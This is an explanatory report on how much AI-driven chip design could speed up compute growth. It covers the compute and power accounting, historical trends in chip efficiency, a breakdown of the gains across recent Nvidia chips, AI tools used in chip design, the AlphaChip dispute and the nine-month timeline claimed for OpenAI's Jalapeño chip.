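# Hardware and energy limits on compute growth from AI-driven chip design

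## What has to be estimated: better chips, more chips and the power to run them

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. AI developers run hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres.

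Compute is the amount of calculation available for AI. Its unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Compute can mean a rate, in FLOP per second, or a total, in FLOP. For example, a chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a full day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

AI systems now do part of the work of designing AI chips, and some forecasters expect this to make compute grow much faster. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has already risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. How much AI-driven chip design can add depends on how much of that growth comes from design and on what limits the rest.

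### From a plan to a running chip

1. Architects decide what to build: how many cores, how the parts connect, how much power the chip may draw and how fast its clock runs. They weigh these choices against the product plan, the skills of the design team and the possibilities of the manufacturing process, as *How a chip is designed*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes. They also settle on a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology, and the factory supplies a kit of design rules for it.

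2. Engineers describe the circuit as text in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The usual style is register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies how data move between storage elements at each tick of the clock.

3. Engineers check the description. They simulate the circuit, scan the code for errors and prove mathematically that certain parts behave correctly.

4. Design software turns the code into an actual circuit, and engineers use it to place the components and route the wires. If the result is too slow, too large or too hungry for power, the team goes back to the code.

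5. The team runs the last checks on the layout: does it obey the factory's rules, match the intended circuit and stay within its power budget? It then sends the files to the factory. That handover is tape-out, in the definition of the ASEEC ASIC Security Group's *ASIC design flow*, a university laboratory's guide.

6. The factory, or fab, makes photomasks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print the circuit layer by layer onto silicon wafers 300 mm across. Transistors come first and metal wiring afterwards, over hundreds of separate steps.

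7. Workers and machines cut each wafer into individual chips (dies), test them and package the good ones. Advanced packaging sets the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC's version has the name CoWoS.

8. Assemblers mount the packaged chips on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks. A data centre supplies the racks with electricity, cooling and network links.

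Design is the longest stage for most chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a figure of a year or longer for a leading AI chip. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in chip design, gives about two years for a complex logic chip, of which writing and checking the RTL code can take 12 to 14 months. That figure comes from interviews with experts, so it is a rule of thumb. According to the same article, the work is slow even though all of it happens on computers, because a change that looks good early on often looks worse after placement and routing, and engineers may wait days to find out.

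A faster designer can shorten the work up to tape-out, when a chip's finished design is sent for manufacturing. After that, the chip has to be made, and the fabs that exist limit how many wafers can be produced, however good the design is.

### The compute accounting

Two relations connect this sequence to the growth of compute. Later estimates in this reference fill in their terms.

New compute per year = wafers per year × working chips per wafer × peak performance per chip × share of peak reached in use

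Installed compute ≤ available power × energy efficiency

In the first relation, which tracks production, "wafers" needs some care because a finished AI chip requires processor wafers, advanced packaging and HBM. The scarcest of the three limits how many chips can be made. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. A forecaster who looked only at processor wafers that year would have overestimated how many more AI chips could be made.

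The number of working chips per wafer equals the number of dies that fit on the wafer, times the share that pass testing, times the share of those that survive packaging. Epoch AI uses this relation in reverse to estimate wafers consumed from chips sold. It assumes that 50 to 85% of dies typically work at advanced nodes, with lower shares for larger dies. Each packaging failure also destroys a processor die that had already passed its tests.

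A chip's peak performance depends on how many bits each number takes. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, reaches 1,979 teraFLOP per second (a teraFLOP is 10¹² FLOP) with 8-bit numbers and about half that with 16-bit numbers. Comparing one chip's 8-bit peak with another's 16-bit peak therefore overstates the first chip's relative performance about twofold. To put different chips on one scale, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* divides each chip's 8-bit peak by the H100's and reports the result in H100-equivalents.

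No real workload runs at the peak, because chips wait for data from memory, for messages from other chips and for restarts after faults. The usual measure of how much of the peak a run achieves is model FLOPs utilisation. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines it as the calculations a model performs per second, divided by the combined peak of all the chips in the run. According to figures collected in *MLSYSIM* (2026), Meta reached 38 to 43% when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and Google reached 46% with its earlier model PaLM. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% in steady running on Nvidia's newer B300, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

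Utilisation matters as much as peak speed. The B300 in that run has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraFLOP per second, more than twice the H100's. But multiplying peak by utilisation gives about 470 teraFLOP per second for the B300 and roughly 380 to 430 for Meta's H100s. The two teams trained different models with different software, so the comparison does not isolate the chip, but it shows that a chip with twice the peak speed can be only 10 to 25% faster in use.

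The second relation is that electrical power in watts, multiplied by efficiency in FLOP per joule, gives FLOP per second, because a watt is one joule per second. The power figure has to cover the whole installation. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimates that an H100 draws 700 watts by itself and about 1,700 watts at peak with its share of processors, networking, cooling and power distribution. Using the chip's figure alone would understate the electricity needed by more than half.

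An example with invented numbers shows how the relations combine. Fabs devote 100,000 wafers a year to AI chips, and each wafer yields 40 working chips after packaging, for a total of 4 million. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the year's output has a combined peak of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Users achieve 40% of that peak, so new compute is 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

Suppose each chip draws 1,000 watts, including its share of the data centre's other power use. Energy efficiency is then 10¹² FLOP per joule, and the 4 million chips need 4 gigawatts (GW). If utilities connect only 3 GW that year, a million chips sit in storage and the rest deliver 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second.

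If AI designs a chip with twice the peak performance that still draws 1,000 watts, the 3 GW supply delivers 2.4 × 10²¹ operations per second, double the earlier figure. If the new chip draws 2,000 watts, the same supply runs half as many chips and delivers 1.2 × 10²¹, the same as before. When power is the binding limit, a new chip therefore increases total compute only if it performs more operations per joule.

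Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* uses outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each expand their power 2.5- to 3-fold during 2026, and infers about four times as much compute. The remaining factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.6 has to come from better energy efficiency.

### Three feedback loops, and the terms they reach

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three ways that better AI could lead to better AI. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

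- In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other software, which yields better AI from the same chips.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Existing factories then turn out better chips, and those chips run better AI.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and operate more factories, including the mining and transport behind them. More chips then run more AI.

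The chip technology loop combines AI-driven chip design with process research, which improves how fabs manufacture chips of any design. Forethought points out that a fab can often start printing a new design without delay, whereas an improvement by ASML requires building and installing machines first. Forethought judges that the chip technology loop would more likely than not accelerate by itself, but this judgement covers both parts together and does not carry over to chip design alone.

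The table sets the terms of the accounting against the kinds of work that change them.

| Term | AI-driven chip design | Process research | More factories and power plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per year | No direct effect | Faster machines, fewer steps | More wafers |
| Working chips per wafer | Smaller or more fault-tolerant dies | Fewer defects | No direct effect |
| Peak performance per chip | Better circuits, shorter number formats | More and faster transistors | No direct effect |
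| Share of peak reached in use | Better balance of arithmetic and memory | Faster memory, denser packaging | No direct effect |
| Energy efficiency | Less wasted switching and data movement | Less energy per switch | No direct effect |
| Available power | No direct effect | No direct effect | More power |

Improving each chip can also reduce the number of chips produced. A designer can double a chip's performance by doubling its area, but then half as many chips fit on the wafer, and a larger share of them fail. Performance per wafer is therefore safer to track than performance per chip. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to have six times the H100's peak performance on about 2.4 times the silicon, so he counted a 2.5-fold improvement.

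Dean's April 2025 forecast also includes an estimate of the design term. For 2027 he projected AI silicon equal in area to 25 million H100s, with 2.4 times the H100's performance per unit of area, or 60 million H100-equivalents of new compute. He would have expected a factor of 2.2 without AI's help in design, so that help adds about 9% to the year's output. He kept the effect small because improvements are getting harder to find and because he expected AI companies to direct most of their automated research elsewhere. The forecast is one person's judgement and covers less than three years. With a design cycle of about two years, even a large speed-up in design would barely have time to reach data centres in that period.

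### Ceilings, rates and delays

A ceiling is a value that no amount of money or effort can exceed. It limits how far growth can go but doesn't show when growth will stop. For instance, physics sets a minimum energy for certain operations, which limits how many operations per joule conventional computing can perform. Forethought estimates that chip technology has around six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of improvement left, about two of them within the current way of building chips.

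A rate is how much the world can make or install in a year. For example, Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, up from 35,000 to 40,000 a year earlier. Raising a rate takes machines and buildings, which have production rates of their own.

A delay is the time a step takes regardless of demand. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates about half a year to buy tens of thousands of GPUs, one to two years for a large data centre, two years for a major fab upgrade and four to five years for a new leading-edge fab. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Some of these delays can be shortened. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although that is far from typical.

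In a second invented example of how they interact, the world has 10 units of compute and its fabs add 4 units a year. AI produces a design with twice the performance per wafer at the same power per chip, and fabs can switch to it after one year. After two years the stock is 10 + 4 + 8 = 22 units, 22% more than the 18 units the old design would have given. If AI cuts the wait to six months, the stock reaches 24 units. With no wait it reaches 26, which is 44% more than with the old design. The gain is smaller than the doubling in performance because the existing stock doesn't improve and fabs can make only a limited number of wafers in two years. If physical limits allowed only one doubling, no later design could repeat the gain.

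Leaving out one of these limits biases a forecast in a predictable direction. A forecaster who considers only the ceiling will mistake six orders of magnitude of room for imminent growth. One who considers only rates will extend the trend in factory output and miss both a jump in performance per wafer and the point where such jumps are no longer possible.

A shorter design cycle speeds up compute growth only if each new chip still improves enough on the last. Suppose a new chip comes out every two years and doubles performance, so performance grows 1.41-fold a year. If AI cuts the cycle to one year and each chip still doubles performance, growth rises to twofold a year. But if part of the doubling came from a new process node that still arrives every two years, each annual chip will improve by less. If each improves performance 1.41-fold, customers get new models twice as often, but compute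 grows no faster than before.

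## Measuring the baseline: how fast chips have improved

Compute would keep growing even without AI-driven chip design, so forecasters need to know the current growth rate before claiming that AI will raise it. Some of that growth comes from six decades of shrinking transistors. The rest is newer and comes from number formats with fewer bits, larger chips that draw more power, and much larger chip orders.

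### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip computes by turning billions of them on and off. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted a doubling every year in 1965 and changed it to every two years in 1975. The two-year figure has held up well. Transistor counts doubled about 26 times in the 53 years between Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were first sold in late 2024 and have 208 billion.

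Part of the increase came from using more silicon. The 1971 processor covered 12 mm², while a Blackwell chip has two large dies that together cover about 1,600 mm². The number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.7 years over the period. The most recent doubling, from Nvidia's A100 of 2020 to Blackwell, took about four and a half years, even though the industry now spends far more on research than it did in Moore's day.

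For a long time smaller transistors also used proportionally less power. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink all the dimensions of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor κ. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical value of κ for one generation of chips. The effects are:

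- κ², or about 2, times as many transistors fit in the same area.
- Each transistor switches κ times as fast.
- The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance (the charge needed per volt) times voltage squared. Both capacitance and voltage fall by a factor of κ, so the energy falls by κ³, or about 2.7.

Power per unit of area is the number of transistors in that area, times the energy per switch, times the switches per second, so it changes by a factor of κ² × 1/κ³ × κ = 1. Each generation therefore offered twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, for the same electricity and heat.

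Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage rises exponentially as the voltage needed to turn it on falls. With a fixed supply voltage, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ. The same calculation then gives κ² × 1/κ × κ = κ², so power per unit area doubles with each generation if the chip runs at full speed.

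Cooling could not keep up with that. The National Research Council puts the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per processor. It also points out that designers had made the problem worse by raising clock speeds faster than the transistors improved. Single-processor performance had grown by more than 50% a year for 16 years, but growth slowed sharply in the early 2000s. Manufacturers then held clock speeds roughly steady and used the extra transistors to add cores.

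AI suits this kind of chip because it relies on multiplying large tables of numbers, work that splits easily into thousands of small calculations that can run at the same time. But without Dennard scaling, a chip with twice as many transistors usually needs more power.

### Koomey's law

Koomey's law describes the growth in computations per joule. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimate that modern processors perform about 10¹⁵ times as many computations per joule as ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1946. That is about 50 doublings in 77 years, or one every year and a half.

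Progress in AI chips has been slower than that long-run average. Epoch AI found in 2023 that the energy efficiency of chips used for machine learning had doubled every 3.0 years since 2010. That study measured 32-bit arithmetic, which leaves out tensor cores, the circuits that AI developers use most. Chipmakers began adding these in about 2017. They only multiply small tables of numbers, usually in 16 bits or fewer. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years for the leading chips at 16 bits. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule on this measure. Ho and colleagues expect conventional chips can still improve 50- to 1,000-fold before they meet physical limits.

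### Yearly gains in speed and price

AI chips have become faster at a steady rate for a given number format. Rahman finds that performance grew 36% a year at 16 bits, with a similar trend at 32 bits, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. The estimate depends on which chips it includes. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it estimated that raw operations per second grew only about 20% a year, before counting tensor cores and shorter formats.

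Those two additions have made chips much faster. In the 2023 study, Epoch AI compared each chip's speed in shorter formats with its own 32-bit speed. On average, tensor cores made chips about 8 times faster at 16 bits, 13 times at 8 bits and 18 times at 4 bits. At the historical pace, an 18-fold gain would have taken more than nine years. But chipmakers can't keep shortening the formats for long. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit per number.

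Performance per dollar has recently grown faster than performance at a fixed number format. Epoch AI divides the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. By this measure, performance per dollar grew 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. To compare number formats, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts twice as much as a 4-bit one.

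The growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still paying for H100s, and then roughly doubled in a year as they switched to Blackwell. The estimated growth rate therefore depends heavily on the dates chosen. The trend also covers only three years and one major change of generation, so 49% is a weak guide to the next decade.

Prices also include profit. Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times the H100's performance per dollar in these figures, but Google pays roughly what the chip costs to make, while H100 buyers also pay Nvidia's large margin. If Nvidia cut its margin, or if spending moved to Google's chips, average performance per dollar would rise without an improvement in chip technology.

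### Where the gains came from: the A100 to the B300

Nvidia's recent chips show how much each source of improvement contributes. The B300, a Blackwell chip first sold in 2025, is the newest with substantial recorded sales. Its successor, Rubin, has started shipping, but Nvidia had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026, according to Epoch AI.

The table combines Nvidia's published specifications with the relative speeds, power ratings and prices that Epoch AI uses to estimate chip sales. The Blackwell areas follow from a density of about 130 million transistors per square millimetre.

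| | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sold | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
| TSMC process | 7 nm | 4 nm | 4 nm | 4 nm |
| Transistors (billions) | 54 | 80 | 208 | 208 |
| Silicon area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| 8-bit peak (H100 = 1) | 0.32 | 1 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| 8-bit peak per watt (H100 = 1) | 0.55 | 1 | 1.47 | 1.26 |
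| Price (dollars) | 12,000 | 25,000 | 37,000 | 43,000 |

At 8 bits the B300 is eight times as fast as the A100, and the ratio at 16 bits is the same. To find the sources of the gain, write performance as a product:

Performance = silicon area × transistors per unit of area × performance per transistor

The first factor reflects chip size. The second depends mostly on the process node, and the third on architecture and clock speed. Changing the number format then multiplies the result. In the table below, the buyer uses 16-bit numbers on the A100, 8-bit numbers on the H100 and 4-bit numbers on the B300.

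| Source of gain | A100 to H100 | H100 to B300 | A100 to B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.9 |
| Transistors per mm² | 1.50 | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| Performance per transistor | 2.15 | 0.97 | 2.1 |
| **Gain at a fixed format** | **3.2** | **2.5** | **8.0** |
| Shorter number format | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **Gain with the format change** | **6.3** | **7.6** | **48** |

Most of the H100's performance gain at a fixed number format came from better use of each transistor. Part of this improvement came from raising the clock speed from 1.41 to about 1.8 gigahertz, and most of the rest came from larger tensor cores. From the H100 to the B300, 8-bit performance per transistor did not improve. Nvidia used two dies instead of one, fitted more transistors onto each, and devoted some of them to 4-bit arithmetic.

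The categories overlap somewhat. The H100 and the B300 come from the same family of TSMC processes, so the 1.32-fold rise in density between them probably owes as much to layout as to manufacturing. Halving the number of bits normally doubles the speed, but the B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 because Nvidia enlarged its 4-bit units. The extra factor of 1.5 therefore comes from chip design rather than the number format.

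At a fixed format, performance per unit of area rose about 4.1-fold over five years, or 33% a year. Denser transistors and better use of each transistor contributed about equally.

Part of the eightfold gain came from using more power. The B300 draws 3.5 times as much electricity as the A100, so it is only 2.3 times as efficient at a fixed format. That is an improvement of 18% a year, less than half the 40% a year that Epoch AI reported in 2024 for the leading chips. The power ratings in Epoch AI's data imply that Google's TPU v7 is more efficient than Nvidia's chips. By those ratings, it performs 1.7 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as the H100, compared with 1.26 times for the B300.

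Rubin will probably continue the pattern. It moves to a 3 nm process with about 1.4 times Blackwell's transistor density, on dies of about the same size. If a higher clock speed adds another factor of 1.4, 16-bit performance roughly doubles. In 2025 Nvidia announced a 3.3-fold gain at 8 bits, so the rest would have to come from devoting more of the chip to short formats.

### Errors in comparing peak speeds

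Comparing an older chip's 16-bit peak with a newer chip's 8-bit peak overstates the gain twofold, and using the newer chip's 4-bit peak overstates it sixfold. The 48-fold gain in the table is real for a developer who can move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers without damaging the model, but a developer who has to stay at 16 bits gains only eightfold. Shorter formats suit running a finished model better than training one, because training needs more precision.

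Even a careful measure can obscure the effect of number format. In Epoch AI's figures, the B300 delivers about a third more performance per dollar than the B200 because its 4-bit arithmetic is faster. At 8 bits, the B300 is no faster than the B200, yet it costs 16% more and draws 17% more power.

Another error is to compare a sparse peak with a dense one. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips can skip half of the multiplications when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a matrix are zero. Nvidia therefore publishes a sparse peak twice as high as the dense peak, which counts every multiplication. Most models do not have zeros in this pattern, so the dense figure is usually the right one.

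Comparing a sparse peak with a dense one overstates improvement, as does comparing an 8-bit peak with a 16-bit one, and the two errors multiply. The H100's sparse 8-bit peak of 3,958 teraFLOP per second is 12.7 times the A100's dense 16-bit peak of 312. Sparsity and the shorter format each account for a factor of two, so the like-for-like gain is 3.2-fold.

Peak speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips evidently do more agent work per unit of peak speed.

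### Growth of the largest systems

Buyers also combine more chips into each system. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, tracks the machines that companies and governments use for AI. Each year, the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold, their power needs doubled, and their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold. In March 2025 the largest, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts and had cost an estimated 7 billion dollars.

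BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor presentation that draws on Epoch AI's data, attributes the performance growth equally to a 1.6-fold annual increase in the number of chips and a 1.6-fold annual increase in performance per chip. Performance per chip rose partly because chips became larger and used more power, not only because the technology improved. Performance per watt rose only 1.34-fold a year, so about three quarters of the growth in performance, measured in doublings, required matching growth in electricity use.

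The newest growth rates are higher. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. These records depend on a handful of projects, and they can rise faster than the world's total when companies concentrate their chips in fewer places.

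### Growth of total capacity

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. Epoch inferred the number of chips sold each quarter from company revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, converted each type to H100-equivalents, and fitted an exponential trend to the quarterly totals. The data before 2024 cover only Nvidia and Google, but other makers accounted for less than a tenth of production then, so the gap should matter little.

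The lower figure of 2.5-fold a year since 2024 comes from an October 2026 update and means a doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* explains that the two estimates are compatible because the earlier one includes 2023, when sales of computing power grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2.5-fold figure is the better baseline for a forecast that starts now. Growth shows signs of slowing further within the period since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant, and they may only reflect the wait for Rubin.

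Both estimates describe sales per quarter, and the installed stock can grow at a different rate. Suppose sales in three successive years are 1, 6 and 15 units. Sales grow 2.5-fold in the third year, but the stock grows 3.1-fold, from 7 to 22 units, because it was still small relative to sales after the previous year's surge. Something similar happened in 2025, when the world's stock of AI compute tripled and newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at that rate.

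Spending on chips can grow without the chips getting faster. Nvidia's revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia sold about 57,000 chips of the H100 family in the first quarter of 2023 and 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024. The later quarter's chips supplied 14 times as much computing power in total, but each had the same peak speed as the earlier ones.

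Counting chips, by contrast, can understate growth in computing power. Nvidia sold about 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and about 1.03 million a year later, yet the computing power sold rose 2.9-fold, because most of the later chips were Blackwells. The chips sold in the later quarter also used about 1.8 times as much silicon in total. So more than half of the growth, measured in doublings, came from more silicon, and the rest came from more performance per unit of area. Some of that gain in performance per area is an artefact of the 2024 sales, which included many H20s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules for China.

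Dean divided growth the same way for the whole industry in 2025, forecasting that compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, with better chips contributing a factor of 1.35 and greater production a factor of 1.65. The 35% annual gain from better chips is close to the 33% annual rise in Nvidia's performance per unit of area from the A100 to the B300. If better chips also contribute a factor of 1.35 to the current growth of 2.5-fold a year, greater production contributes the remaining factor of about 1.85.

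Better chip design and manufacturing mainly affect the annual chip-improvement factor of 1.35. Suppose AI doubled the pace of improvement, so that each year brought two years' worth of gains. The factor would rise to 1.35², or about 1.8, and total growth would go from 2.5-fold to about 3.4-fold a year, provided production kept growing as before and power companies could supply the extra electricity.

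## Finding what AI shortens: AI in chip design and the steps that follow it

Better chips contribute a factor of about 1.35 a year to the growth of compute. AI can raise that factor by improving designs or by finishing them sooner, and companies now report both. Most of the evidence for better designs is savings of about 10% in parts of a chip. The evidence for faster design comes mostly from one project, OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. In either case, a factory still needs months to make the chip.

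### How engineers use AI at each stage

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens take more than 90% of the revenue from chip-design software, known as electronic design automation (EDA), according to Huxiu. In the early 2020s they added machine learning that tries many settings for placement and routing and learns from earlier runs. Engineers still supply the design and its targets. By 2024, Cadence and Synopsys had announced that customers had completed hundreds of designs with these machine-learning tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

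Language models can do more because circuit code is text. An agent is a language model that runs other software, reads the output and decides what to try next. In chip design, an agent edits the RTL code, starts a simulation, searches the log for the cause of any failure and edits the code again.

OpenAI tested this ability on two small open-source processors. Each model received the original code and had to raise the number of instructions the processor could execute per second. OpenAI scored each design by multiplying its instructions per clock cycle, measured on programs the models had not seen, by its estimated maximum clock frequency. A design scored zero if it failed a check or used more than 16 times the original area. When the models had equal budgets, the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average score on both processors.

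All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one. But starting from scratch let them leave out features such as performance counters, which may explain part of the difference. The area limit was also very loose, and nobody checked the timing after physical layout. The test is therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how they would do on a commercial chip.

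Arithmetic circuits suit automated search especially well. Many arrangements of gates can multiply two numbers, and software can often prove that a new arrangement gives the same answer as the old one for every input. A synthesis tool, which turns code into gates, then estimates the new circuit's area and speed.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, presented in May 2025, searches for better code. Language models propose changes, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become starting points for the next round. Google's engineers gave it the Verilog code of a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit from the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. AlphaEvolve rewrote the code to remove unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming TPU.

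The AlphaEvolve white paper adds that the synthesis tools independently found this saving later in the design process. So although AlphaEvolve improved code that experts had already optimised, the change may not have made the finished chip any smaller.

People still choose the architecture in most projects. The startup Architect Labs has gone furthest in handing design work to AI with its Redwood chip. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company says its AI then wrote and checked the circuit code in under two weeks. As Tom's Hardware points out, Redwood has not reached tape-out. It runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, and its claimed efficiency is a projection.

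### Why checking takes most of the engineering time

Functional verification, which checks that a circuit does what its designers intended, takes about 60% of engineering time, and writing RTL code takes about 25%. Huxiu got these figures from ChipAgents, a startup that has an interest in them because it sells AI agents for both tasks.

Checking takes so long because a circuit has too many possible inputs to test. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take 585 years. Formal proofs can cover a single multiplier, but a whole processor also stores data, and its behaviour depends on the order of past events. Engineers therefore choose tests that are likely to expose errors, and must repeat many of them after each change. An error that reaches the factory can delay the chip by months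 and cost more than ten million dollars for a second tape-out.

Slow tools limit how much a faster designer can help. Suppose engineers spend two days revising a circuit and then wait three days for layout and timing results. An AI that revises the circuit instantly would cut each round from five days to three, making the work about 1.7 times as fast. To speed up further, the team would need faster tools, fewer rounds or many attempts in parallel.

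Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, has described engineers starting hundreds of agents that run verification, timing and area optimisation in parallel overnight. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of a failure and adjust the settings. Running attempts in parallel saves time when they are independent, but a team still has to wait when each attempt depends on the result of the last.

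### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

AlphaChip is Google's system for floorplanning, the stage at which engineers decide where the large blocks of a chip go. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues presented it in *Nature* in 2021, in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error on a numerical reward:

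1. A neural network reads the netlist, the list of a circuit's components and the connections between them.
2. It places the macros, which are large components such as memory blocks, one at a time on a grid.
3. A conventional algorithm places the much smaller logic gates around them.
4. The program calculates a reward, −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density), where λ and γ are fixed weights. Shorter wires and less crowding give a higher reward.
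5. The network adjusts its choices to raise the reward and starts again.

The reward is a quick substitute for a full layout and timing run, which would take too long to repeat thousands of times. The researchers first trained the network on earlier TPU blocks so that it could apply what it learned to new ones. They reported that it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in under six hours, a task that had taken engineers months.

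Other researchers could not confirm the advantage. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested the code that Google had released. In many of their tests, Cadence's commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, did as well as Google's method or better. The team also found that the quick reward poorly predicted the quality of the final layout. Igor Markov, a researcher at Synopsys, argued separately that the *Nature* paper lacked the public data and strong comparisons needed to support its claims.

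Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They objected that the San Diego team had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested older manufacturing processes. They also noted that Markov's employer sells competing tools. But outsiders could not have fully repeated the training on earlier blocks, because Google's blocks were proprietary. *Nature* attached a warning to Google's original paper in 2023 while its editors investigated. In 2024 it removed the warning and published an addendum with more detail on the method.

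Google DeepMind said in 2024 that three generations of TPU had used AlphaChip, and Ricursive Intelligence (2026), the company Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded, puts the number at four. This continued use is good evidence that the tool is useful to Google's engineers, but it does not show whether AlphaChip beats the best commercial software, because outsiders cannot run both on the same TPU blocks. Floorplanning is also only one stage of design, so even a large cut in floorplanning time shortens the whole project by much less.

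### When Jalapeño's nine months began

OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with the chipmaker Broadcom to run trained AI models, a task called inference. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the project had gone "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out in just nine months". It called this probably the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip built for a particular use.

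*OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (ServeTheHome, 2026) reports a more precise description from the August conference, in which the nine months run from the first RTL code to tape-out and the architectural concept dates from late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, date the start of design work even earlier, to mid-2024, and tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months after the first hiring.

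The first RTL code was written in about February 2025, counting back nine months from the November 2025 tape-out in the SemiAnalysis account. This fits OpenAI's statement that its models began helping with the design in early 2025. Engadget's *Jalapeño is the first AI chip from OpenAI and Broadcom* reports that the two companies announced their partnership only in October 2025, so most of the design work came before the announcement. Ho told Tom's Hardware, in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, that the work started in November 2025, but SemiAnalysis gives that as the month of tape-out.

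The starting point matters because Ho compares the nine months with an old norm of 18 to 24 months. Futurum applies that range to the time from concept to tape-out and already considers it fast. Jalapeño took roughly 11 to 13 months from concept to tape-out, or 16 counting from the first hiring. That is 2 to 13 months less than the old norm.

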